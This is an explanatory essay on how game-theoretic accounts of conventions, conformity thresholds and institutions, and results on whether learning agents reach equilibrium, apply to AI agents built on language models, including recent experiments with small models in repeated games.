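# How AI agents that anticipate one another change conventions, conformity and institutions

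## What makes a convention or an institution an equilibrium?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though another pattern would also have worked. Driving on the right is the usual example. Money and language are older examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts Hume's view that both arise without any explicit promise. Institutions such as property or a central bank are more elaborate, but many economists and political scientists explain why they last in much the same way. On this view, an institution is a set of rules that lasts because following and enforcing them is each participant's best response to the others doing so.

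Conventions and institutions depend on what the participants expect of one another. They may therefore work differently when the participants are AI agents, which are programs (now usually built on large language models) that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An AI agent can form expectations about another agent in ways that people cannot, and the other agent may be a copy of it. The terms for analyzing these cases come from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

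### Games, best replies and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player's best reply is the strategy with the highest payoff for that player, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose two people want to meet for dinner and can each go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Both going to Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to Fabio's. This is a coordination game because it has several equilibria and each player does best by matching the other.

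An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would get more if both cooperated.

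Sometimes players do better by following a shared signal. In a variant of the dinner example, one person prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's, and meeting is worth 2 to the person who gets their preferred place and 1 to the other. If they randomise separately, each going to their favourite two times in three, they often miss each other and each averages only 2/3. If both watch a single coin toss and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, each averages 3/2, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light is another such shared signal, which drivers use to coordinate at a crossroads.

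### The two-rule example

A coordination game with fixed payoffs shows how a large population can stay with the worse of two conventions. Its members deal with each other in pairs, and each follows either an old rule or a new one. For example, they might be traders choosing between an old form of contract, which always gives some protection, and a new form, which is worthless unless the other side accepts it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

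| | B follows the new rule | B follows the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| A follows the new rule | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A follows the old rule | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Either rule is a Nash equilibrium if everyone follows it. When everyone follows the old rule, a person who switches alone sees their payoff drop from 3 to 0. When everyone follows the new rule, a person who switches back alone sees it drop from 4 to 2. Game theorists call such equilibria strict, because anyone who deviates alone does worse.

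Which rule is better for a person depends on the share of others, *p*, they expect to follow the new one. The new rule gives an average payoff of 4*p*, and the old rule gives 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − *p*. The new rule is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 0.6. A person who expects half the others to follow the new rule would get 2 from it on average and 2.5 from the old one.

The new rule is therefore payoff-dominant, meaning it is the equilibrium that gives everyone the highest payoff. The old rule is risk-dominant, which makes it the better bet for a player who is unsure what the others will do. The old rule will last as long as each person expects no more than 60% of the others to change, even if nobody is mistaken, stubborn or fond of it.

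The same figure determines which equilibria are stable. An equilibrium is stable if behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance, which always depends on how people adjust. Suppose that now and then someone looks at the current share and switches to the rule with the higher payoff. If 55% start on the new rule, people drift back to the old one until nobody uses the new one. If 65% start on the new rule, everyone ends up using it. The set of starting points from which behaviour ends at an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction. The old rule's basin is every share below 60%, and the new rule's is every share above it. At exactly 60%, both rules have a payoff of 2.4 and nobody gains by switching, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. It is unstable because even the smallest change in the share leads everyone to one rule or the other.

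In this example 60% is also the critical mass, the share that must change before the rest follow. There are separate theorems about whether agents that are all predicting one another reach an equilibrium at all.

### Lewis on convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the analysis of convention from which most later work starts, in a book of 1969. Lewis wanted to explain how people can share a convention, above all a language, when they never sat down to agree on one. The answer was that a convention solves a coordination problem that keeps coming back, and that it perpetuates itself because nobody has reason to leave it while others conform. On Lewis's definition, a regularity in a population's behaviour in some recurrent situation is a convention if and only if these five things are true:

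- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all but at most one person conform;
- there is an alternative, incompatible with the first, to which everyone would prefer general conformity on the same proviso.

They must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis also gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

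The fourth condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, because I must not only lose by deviating but also want the others to conform. Seumas Miller tested this condition on the stag hunt, a game in which hunters who go after a stag together get 2 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the others do. A hare hunter has no reason to care what the others hunt, so hunting hare is not a convention on Lewis's definition. The old rule in the two-rule example narrowly qualifies, because its followers get 3 with each other and only 2 with someone who has switched to the new rule.

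Critics have challenged almost every part of the definition. Margaret Gilbert objected that a convention can persist even when few people follow it, as with thank-you notes after a dinner party, and that a convention concerns what people ought to do as well as what they do. Lewis had already partly replied that anyone who breaks an established convention acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, so others will tend to reproach or distrust them, and the convention tends to become a norm. Gilbert answered that this tendency is not enough, because rational agents could follow a Lewis convention without ever thinking of enforcing it. People are unlikely to behave this way, though software agents are somewhat more likely to.

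Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has alternatives. An isolated society might believe on religious grounds that its language is the only possible one, but the language would still be conventional. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have argued against the common-knowledge condition. If these critics are right, participants in a convention need correct and steady expectations, but they don't need to be able to explain them.

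### Institutions as equilibria

The economist Douglass North described institutions as the rules of the game, constraints that people devise for themselves. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, point out that this does not explain why people follow the rules, because it treats enforcement only as a cost. If a legislature decreed that women drive on the right and men on the left, no driver would have good reason to obey, and the decree would not become an institution. Greif and Kingston conclude that a rule can coordinate people, but that people are motivated by how they expect others to behave. Those others include police and judges, whose conduct needs the same kind of explanation.

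The rule in force can differ from the rule on paper, as speed limits show. In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2014) describe American highways where the official limit is 65 miles per hour but many cars travel at anything up to 75. The police gain little by fining a driver who does 67, but it makes sense for them to fine those who go well over the limit. Drivers know this and keep below about 75. Neither the police nor the drivers have a reason to change their behavior, given what the other group does. The effective limit is therefore 75, although the legal limit is 65.

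In 1981, Andrew Schotter was among the first to define institutions as equilibria of games. Randall Calvert went further in 1995, saying that an institution is nothing separate from "rational behavior, conditioned on expectations about the behavior and reactions of others" (quoted in Shepsle 2005, *Rational Choice Institutionalism*). Shepsle illustrates this with a children's baseball game. The children adapt the official rules to their field, and a ball in the creek earns one extra base. But the child who owns the bat may threaten to go home unless such a ball counts as a home run. If one player can do that, the rules were never in equilibrium and the institution is fragile.

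A pure equilibrium account is too broad, however. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium, but nobody would call it an institution. Hindriks and Guala therefore add conditions, building on Avner Greif and Masahiko Aoki. Aoki defined an institution as a self-sustaining pattern of interaction that people represent to themselves in rules they all know. Hindriks and Guala use property in land as their example. Two people each decide whether to use a plot. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each; if both hold back, they get 1 each; if only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. Both players face the same payoffs, so they can't use the payoffs to decide who should give way. The rule "whoever came first uses the land" lets them base their choices on who arrived first. Neither gains by ignoring the rule if the other follows it, and if each comes first half the time,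 each averages 1.5.

Male *Pararge aegeria* butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and an intruder nearly always yields to the male that was there first. This is a correlated equilibrium, since each male's action depends on who arrived first, but it is the only one the butterflies can play. People can put a rule into words, drop it and adopt another. Hindriks and Guala therefore describe an institution as a rule in equilibrium that combines a coordination problem, a signal on which the players condition their actions, and a symbolic representation of what each player is to do. Language-model agents take in rules as text, so requiring a symbolic representation would hardly exclude them.

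Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, replied that Lewis's equilibrium theory is the fundamental one and that the ordinary Nash concept suits it best. The choice of equilibrium concept matters less than it may seem, because if the game includes the signal as a chance event that both players observe, following the signal becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

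Whether a norm holds can depend on the signal its followers respond to. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) builds on work by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay and represents a norm as a prescription of what to do on seeing a signal, paired with a description of what the other party will do. The norm is rational to follow if the prescription is a best reply to the behaviour described. For example, two drivers meet at a crossing, and each would like to go while the other stops. A light that often shows red to both keeps them safe, but it also gives a driver who sees red reason to expect that the other has stopped. If the light shows red to both often enough, going becomes the better reply. A norm can therefore fail because its followers predict one another's behaviour too well.

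### Thresholds and conformity

In the two-rule example everyone has the same payoffs and so the same tipping point, but in real populations these vary. A person to whom a deal under the new rule was worth 9 instead of 4 would switch once 30% of others had, and a person who got more than 3 from the new rule even when alone would not wait for anybody. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, builds a model of conformity on such differences. It defines a person's threshold as the share of the group that must act before that person does, which is the point at which the person begins to gain more than they lose by joining.

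In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square each have a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though only one person's threshold differs, and only by 1. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer people's dispositions from what the group does.

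In the general model, let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Even when thresholds are smoothly distributed, a small change in their spread can cause a large change in how many people join. If thresholds in a crowd of 100 are normally distributed with a mean of 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2.

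This sensitivity comes partly from assuming that people apply their thresholds without error. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people occasionally join or drop out by mistake, at an average error rate of about 3% in one setting, and the outcome became more predictable. A gap in the thresholds no longer stops the process permanently, because sooner or later someone joins by mistake and the process can continue. This matters for populations of identical programs, which may lack both the varied thresholds that help a cascade spread and the errors that can restart it after it stalls.

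In Granovetter's model, people react to what others have already done, not to what they expect others to do. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Michael Chwe modeled people who anticipate one another. Each wants to take part only if enough others will, and they tell each other their thresholds through a social network. Tightly knit groups then provide the common knowledge that collective action needs, and Chwe concluded that the classic bandwagon models overstate how fragile such action is. For example, ten people who each have a threshold of ten would never act in Granovetter's model, but they can act at once if they know one another's thresholds.

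### Ways of anticipating another agent

The way an agent forms its expectations can determine which equilibrium it helps to sustain. The simplest method is to predict a partner's action from past behavior, which does not require knowing the reasons for that behavior. If seven of the last ten partners followed the new rule, an agent might set *p* at 0.7, which gives the new rule an expected payoff of 2.8 and the old rule 2.3.

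An agent may instead forecast the other's reasoning, including how the other reasons about it. In level-*k* models, a level-1 agent chooses the best response to a choice made without reasoning, a level-2 agent chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. If the unreasoned choice in the two-rule example is a coin toss, level-1 agents pick the old rule and agents at every higher level match them, so further reasoning does not lead this population to the better rule.

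An agent that forecasts how others will learn may follow the new rule among followers of the old one, accepting 0 instead of 3 for a while, to raise their estimate of *p*. Researchers call this shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent will learn to do. In a lasting pair, the agent loses 3 in each round of sacrifice and gains 1 in each later round on the new rule, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the relationship is long or the other agent learns quickly.

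Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss agents that treat their own choices as evidence. Suppose an AI system plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent that came out of the same training. Whichever option it chooses, the other agent has probably chosen the same. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what an agent should expect on learning that it has chosen them, favours cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and it favours defecting because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Philosophers have argued over the two theories since Robert Nozick set out the conflict in 1969. In the two-rule example, an agent that is certain its partner will choose as it does only has to compare 4 with 3, and the 60% condition no longer applies.

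Finally, an agent may read the other's code. If each program begins by running the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. Programs that avoid this loop can reach outcomes that are unavailable to players who cannot read each other's code. The simplest such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both sides submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else.

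People use the first three methods every day. The other two matter more for software because developers can copy and inspect it. They routinely copy programs, so an AI agent may well meet a near-copy of itself, for instance when several people use the same product to act for them. They can also open a program and inspect it, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress in *An Economy of AI Agents* that language models have hundreds of billions of parameters and that how they work is still largely mysterious. Someone who has another agent's files can run it and watch what it does, but that isn't enough to understand why it acts that way. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents might leave messages for their later selves, and that their goals might change in the middle of a game, by their own choice or because someone reprograms them.

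Programs also act faster than people can step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped by about 9% in a very short time, and high-frequency trading firms played a major role. The crash is evidence about speed and interaction, but it is weak evidence about agents that reason about one another, since the trading programs of 2010 were not language models.

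Hadfield and Koh expect even slight differences between human and AI behaviour to grow in equilibrium. An example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows how a slight difference in goals can grow in this way. Two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if the levels are equal. If both choose 7, both get 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5. Each agent has a reason to undercut the other until both reach 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2. With a longer scale of quality levels, the bonus can be arbitrarily small relative to the quality at stake, and the agents still end at 0.

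## Do agents that predict each other settle down?

In an equilibrium, no agent has a reason to change its behaviour alone, but this definition does not explain how agents would get there. When an agent learns about its partner, the partner's behaviour keeps changing because the partner is learning too, partly from the agent's own moves. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s and have proved that learning agents must settle under some assumptions and cannot under others. The assumptions differ in what the agents believe, what they know and which game they are playing.

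### Bayesian learning and the grain of truth

The main positive result is in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players repeat the same game forever and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies. It revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards the hypotheses that best predicted the observed moves, and plays a best reply to those beliefs. A strategy here is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history, so even a partner that learns and changes course is following one fixed strategy that the others can try to learn.

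Kalai and Lehrer assumed that each player's initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability to the strategy the other player uses. They proved that such players eventually predict each other's play accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

In the two-rule example, suppose A thinks that B follows the new rule in either 30% or 90% of rounds, and gives the higher rate a probability of 10%. A's forecast is then 36%, which is below the critical 60%, so A keeps to the old rule. The odds of the higher rate triple each time B follows the new rule. After two such rounds, the odds are even and the forecast is 60%. After three, it is 75%, and A switches. If A had given the higher rate zero probability, its forecast would have stayed at 30% whatever B did.

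A very small grain is enough. If A gives the truth a weight of 1%, then A's beliefs give any sequence of moves at least a hundredth of its true probability, however long the game lasts. Repeated sizeable errors would eventually push A's probability below that limit, so A's forecasts must become accurate. A best reply to an accurate forecast is nearly a best reply to what the other player is actually doing, so if every player replies this way, they are close to equilibrium.

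A may still be wrong about what B would do in situations that never arise. For instance, A may keep to an arrangement because it fears retaliation that B would never carry out. The result still holds, because some Nash equilibrium has nearly the same visible play, and in that equilibrium B would actually retaliate.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two Bayesian agents with a grain of truth either cooperate forever or, from some point on, defect forever. The equilibrium is also only approximate, and Levy (2015) showed in *Limits to Rational Learning* that play can stay far from what any exact equilibrium would produce.

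### Why prediction and best replies can conflict

The grain of truth condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the beliefs needed for learning tend to rule out the strategies that those same beliefs make optimal, and he generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Ideally, players could learn any strategy in the set they consider possible, the set would contain a best reply to each player's beliefs, and it would be varied enough that the players haven't in effect agreed on an outcome beforehand. In a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all three requirements.

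Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, illustrates the conflict with a game in which two players each choose H or T. They earn 2 each if the first plays H and the second T, 1 each if the first plays T and the second H, and nothing if they match. Each believes that the other chooses with fixed probabilities, like someone tossing a weighted coin. Suppose the first player always plays H. It thinks its partner might also always play H, and if it learned this, it would want to switch to T. Every strategy with fixed probabilities has such an "evil twin", Nachbar's phrase for a partner's strategy to which it is not a best reply. To do well, the player must react to what it sees, but then it is using a strategy that its partner has ruled out.

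Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other even roughly, and almost never come near a Nash equilibrium. One example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each player choosing heads or tails at random with equal chances. Foster and Young made the players uncertain about each other's payoffs. A rational player shows one side for certain unless it is exactly indifferent between the two, so its opponent can try to predict that side and exploit the prediction. But the opponent can exploit it only by making a visible move, and when the first player reacts to that move, the prediction fails.

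Norman pointed out in reply to Nachbar that the evil twin in the H and T game also hurts itself. It earns nothing by playing H against H, so an optimising partner would not keep doing it. Players therefore need to be able to learn only the courses of play that optimising players would produce, not every conceivable one. Norman proved that if players meet this weaker condition and play nearly optimally, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

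In the two-rule example, a partner who wants to hurt me can hold my average payoff down to 2.4 by following the new rule 60% of the time. If I commit to one rule and my partner then picks whatever is worst for me, I can get at most 2, by choosing the old rule. Nachbar's result covers games in which the second figure is below the first for both players, including this one. Norman replaces the spiteful partner with one that picks its own best reply. If I commit to the new rule, such a partner follows it too, and I get 4. That is more than 2.4, so the obstacle disappears. It remains in matching pennies, because a partner that plays its own best reply to my coin always beats me.

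Norman calls the games in which the obstacle remains MM\*. They include matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, at least when players are impatient, but not ordinary coordination games. In coordination games, players can learn even with quite crude beliefs. They can start with equal weight on all strategies that look back over a limited number of rounds, provided they know the limit and it is high enough. The obstacle that remains in MM\* games affects strict Bayesians more than cruder learners. Norman notes that players who respond with some randomness to the past frequencies of each other's moves approach equilibrium in matching pennies, even though they wrongly believe that the other's probabilities are fixed.

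Another answer to Nachbar is to build a set of agents rich enough to contain its own best replies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) does this with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

### Language-model agents that sample from their beliefs

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (March 2026), Enoch Kang applies this line of work to language models and asks whether off-the-shelf models would reach equilibrium in a repeated game. The older theorems assume that each player computes the best reply to everything it believes. Kang argues that language models behave more like samplers, which draw one hypothesis about the partner from their beliefs and reply as if it were true.

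Suppose an agent in the two-rule example is 70% sure that its partner always follows the new rule and 30% sure that it always follows the old one. The expected payoff is 2.8 from the new rule and 2.3 from the old one, so a maximiser always picks the new rule. A sampler picks the new rule 70% of the time and the old rule 30%, and expects 2.65 on average. Kang proves that a sampler's loss, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, is never more than the chance that two independent draws from its beliefs would differ. That chance is 42% here but only about 2% when the agent is 99% sure, because a sampler chooses less randomly as it becomes more certain.

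But a sampler has to learn more than a maximiser. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that cooperates unconditionally looks exactly like one that will defect forever after a single defection, as long as both sides cooperate. The best reply to the first kind of partner is to defect, while a patient player's best reply to the second is to cooperate. A maximiser that sees a 5% chance that its partner is the first kind may safely ignore it, but a sampler will act on that possibility about once in 20 draws.

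Kang's guarantee for samplers therefore rests on several assumptions:

- every agent sees every action, and in the basic version all know the payoffs;
- the game is not one of Norman's MM\* games;
- each agent has a finite menu of hypotheses about the others, and the truth is on it;
- the agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on hypotheses that call for the same planning as the truth;
- the agent carries out the plan that it selects.

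Under these assumptions, for any margin of error, however small, play almost surely reaches a point after which it stays within that margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The measure of closeness gives little weight to the distant future, so events more than ten rounds ahead add at most about 0.001 to the distance. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

A second theorem covers agents that only forecast the next move and respond to it. If their forecasts become accurate, they reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, such as mutual defection. They can't sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards and punishments. A third result extends the first to agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy experience. It also assumes that the true payoffs are among those the agent considers, that the agent knows what kind of noise it faces, and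 that what the others privately observe eventually stops affecting how they play.

Kang tested the predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in matches between two identical copies. One version chose its action directly. Another first forecast its partner's next move, a method known as social chain of thought. The third sampled a hypothesis about the partner's strategy and compared its own possible plans by simulating them. There were five games:

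- Battle of the Sexes is the dinner game in which each person prefers a different restaurant, and the players can share the benefit by taking turns.
- The Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each for cooperation and nothing for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim loses 5.
- In the promotion game, two sellers each choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war. Both promote in the one-round equilibrium, but they can also take turns, with a two-round price war to punish cheating.
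- In the Samaritan game, a helper wants to help whatever happens, so the recipient shirks unless it expects the help to stop.
- In the lemons game, a seller gains by delivering low quality, so a buyer refuses to buy unless the seller has future sales to lose.

When the models knew the payoffs, nearly all of them ended at some equilibrium, though the plain model's results depended on the set-up. In matches of 200 rounds, measured over rounds 161 to 180, it was at an equilibrium 60% of the time in the first two games, 64.5% in the Samaritan game and never in the other two. In another set of runs, each match ended at random after at least 200 rounds, and all versions received the same descriptions of possible strategies. There, the plain model was at an equilibrium 100% of the time in every game except the lemons game, where it never reached one. In both sets, the forecasting version was at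 an equilibrium 100% of the time in every game, and the sampling version was at one between 87.8% and 100% of the time.

This test is lenient because it counts mutual defection as a success, as well as mutual cooperation. In a stricter test, the prompt named a cooperative equilibrium, and the score was how often the models kept to it. The table gives both scores for the hardest condition, in which each model saw only its own noisy payoffs. For the closest comparisons, about one observation in four was misleading. The figures are percentages of late rounds, averaged over 20 matches.

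| Game | Any equilibrium: plain | Any equilibrium: forecasting | Any equilibrium: sampling | Named cooperative equilibrium: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 60.0 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 98.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 60.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 71.2 |
| Promotion | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Samaritan | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| Lemons | 0.0 | 98.5 | 82.5 | 73.8 |

The forecasting version never kept to the cooperative equilibrium, and the plain version did so only in the Samaritan game, 5% of the time. The theory predicts this for agents that look one move ahead. But the sampling version's success is partly due to its scaffolding, the code around the model. The prompt told the model which equilibrium to aim for, and the code gave it a short list of strategies and simulated their consequences. Kang also claims that beliefs concentrate as required only for a sparse menu of strategies,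 and the agents' planning menu may have been broader. The experiment shows that a small model can carry out a cooperative plan with this help, but it is weaker evidence that models deployed separately by different companies would find one.

### Agents that know only their own payoffs

Many learning rules need no beliefs about strategies. For example, an agent might shift towards actions that currently give it higher payoffs. Game theorists call a rule uncoupled if the agent uses only its own payoffs and what has happened so far, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. Most agents acting for different owners are limited to uncoupled rules, because they don't know what the other owners want.

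Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth rule of this kind, which adjusts an agent's strategy continuously according to the current state of play, can lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the argument for a family of three-player games, each with a single equilibrium in which every player is indifferent between their options. Each player's equilibrium probabilities are the ones that keep the others indifferent, so they depend on the others' payoffs. If those payoffs change, a player's equilibrium position can change even though nothing it knows about has changed. Its rule responds identically in all these games, so it must leave the player's strategy unchanged at each of those positions. So if one player alone strays from equilibrium, its rule doesn't pull it back.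 Small disturbances all die out only if the players' pulls towards their own equilibrium positions add up to more than zero. Here each pull is zero, so the equilibrium can't be stable in this sense.

Agents can get round this result by remembering more and experimenting. According to *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014), Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that agents that recall two rounds and choose partly at random can find an equilibrium in every game that has one in which no agent randomises. An agent repeats its action if no one changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply to the others. Otherwise it picks at random. This is in effect a blind search, and it can take very long. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that under any uncoupled rule, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows exponentially with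 the number of players, even if each has only two actions and an approximate equilibrium is enough.

A less ambitious goal is much easier to reach. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned on average if it had chosen some other action every time it chose a particular one. Suppose an agent kept to the old rule for 100 rounds and its partners followed the new rule in 70 of them. It earned 230 and would have earned 280 by following the new rule, so its regret is 0.5 a round. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if every agent drives its regret towards zero, the record of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, and they gave a simple uncoupled rule that does this. If agents only compare their earnings with what a single fixed action would have earned, the record approaches a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*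 (2015) extends that result to games in which players have private information.

These results concern averages, so the agents' behaviour from day to day may never settle. For example, two agents might both follow the new rule on odd days and the old rule on even days. Neither would have any regret, because each plays a best reply every day. Over time their play forms a correlated equilibrium with the date as the signal. Someone who looked only at each agent's totals would see an even split between the rules and might wrongly conclude that the agents were choosing independently.

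An agent may also gain by abandoning the learning rule that everyone else is using. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) examines the ratio of the most an agent could earn by deviating from a rule to what it earns by following it. Across games, this ratio has no upper limit for regret matching or for fictitious play, in which an agent replies to the past frequencies of others' moves. Bajaj and colleagues designed two alternatives that agents have no reason to abandon under mild assumptions, but they showed that when agents cannot fully observe one another, no rule has a bounded ratio in some games. An agent that knows how its partner learns may therefore exploit that partner by shaping what it learns.

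### When anticipation steadies play

An agent can also forecast where its partner is heading without knowing why. In matching pennies, let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which A's and B's chances of showing heads exceed one half. B wins if the coins match, so with suitably scaled payoffs B gains *xy* and A loses the same amount. At equilibrium both are zero. Suppose each agent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that would improve its own payoff, with a step size of 0.1:

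*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − 0.1*y*(*t*)

*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + 0.1*x*(*t*)

Squaring and adding the two lines shows that the squared distance from equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², grows by 1% at every step. This happens because each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the agents' current position, so it ends slightly farther out. After 100 steps, the agents have circled the equilibrium more than one and a half times, and their distance from it has grown by a factor of 1.01 to the power 50, or about 1.64.

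Now let each agent assume that the other will repeat its latest change. A's forecast of B's next position is *y*(*t*) + [*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1)], or 2*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1), and B forecasts A's in the same way:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − 0.1[2*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1)]

*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + 0.1[2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)]

After the first few steps, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.9949, so 100 steps multiply it by about 0.60. The agents still circle the equilibrium, but they now spiral inwards because each responds to where the other is going, which turns each step slightly towards the equilibrium.

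Computer scientists call this an optimistic gradient method. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) reviews proofs that several standard learning methods fail to bring players' current strategies to equilibrium in such games, while optimistic versions succeed when the equilibrium is unique. The idea is older in economics. Reinhard Selten showed in 1991 that a mixed equilibrium that is unstable when two populations react to each other's last move can become stable when each reacts to a forecast of the other's next move. This works in zero-sum games and in two-by-two games without a pure equilibrium, if the adjustments are small. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan showed in 2005 that agents that track the trend in each other's play can reach equilibria that the rules covered by Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem cannot, without learning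 anyone else's payoffs.

But no single way of anticipating works in every game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that for any isolated equilibrium in which players use all their actions, some rule with this kind of extra memory reaches it from nearby, but that every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and mixed equilibrium but differ in whose choices affect whom. A learning rule with anticipation can reach the equilibrium in one game but not the other.

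In coordination games, anticipation can make agents leave a mixed equilibrium faster. Suppose two agents in the two-rule example each follow the new rule with 61% probability, one percentage point above the unstable equilibrium. After ten gradient steps of size 0.02, they are about 2.6 points above it, or about 2.8 points if each also extrapolates the other's latest change. Anticipating agents therefore reach a convention sooner, but if they started at 59%, they would reach the worse convention just as quickly.

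Anticipation can also be harmful when many agents compete for the same thing. In the simulations of *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, agents acted on forecasts of a shared resource, and even a little prediction made them unlikely to converge. A few predictors got more of the resource than the many simpler agents around them, but when most agents were predictors, those that predicted more got less. Each agent may therefore have reason to start predicting even if they all end up worse off.

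### Which conditions deployed agents meet

Whether agents settle depends first on the game. Choosing a file format, a form of contract or a side of the road is a coordination problem, and theory gives fairly good reason to expect agents to settle in such cases. Fraud and fraud detection are closer to matching pennies, because each side gains by being unpredictable to the other. The guarantees for Bayesian agents fail in games of this kind, and whether play settles depends on exactly how the agents adjust.

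The next condition is that agents can learn what their partners are doing. To do this, an agent has to consider the right pattern possible and shift weight towards it. Giving at least a small probability to almost any next move, as language models do, isn't enough. An agent that treats every move as a fair coin toss gives some probability to every finite sequence, yet it still forecasts 50% after a thousand rounds of the new rule. Kang cites evidence that language models do something close to shifting weight towards the right pattern when the same situation keeps recurring. They therefore plausibly meet the condition with a steady partner, but this is less certain when the partner is also adapting.

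Agents must also act well on what they believe, and models without added code may not do so reliably. Kang cites experiments in which models' choices did not match the probabilities they stated. In Kang's own tests, the model was more reliable when it had to write down a forecast before acting, and it kept to a cooperative plan only with code that compared whole strategies. Developers can add such code, so some deployed agents will meet this condition and others won't.

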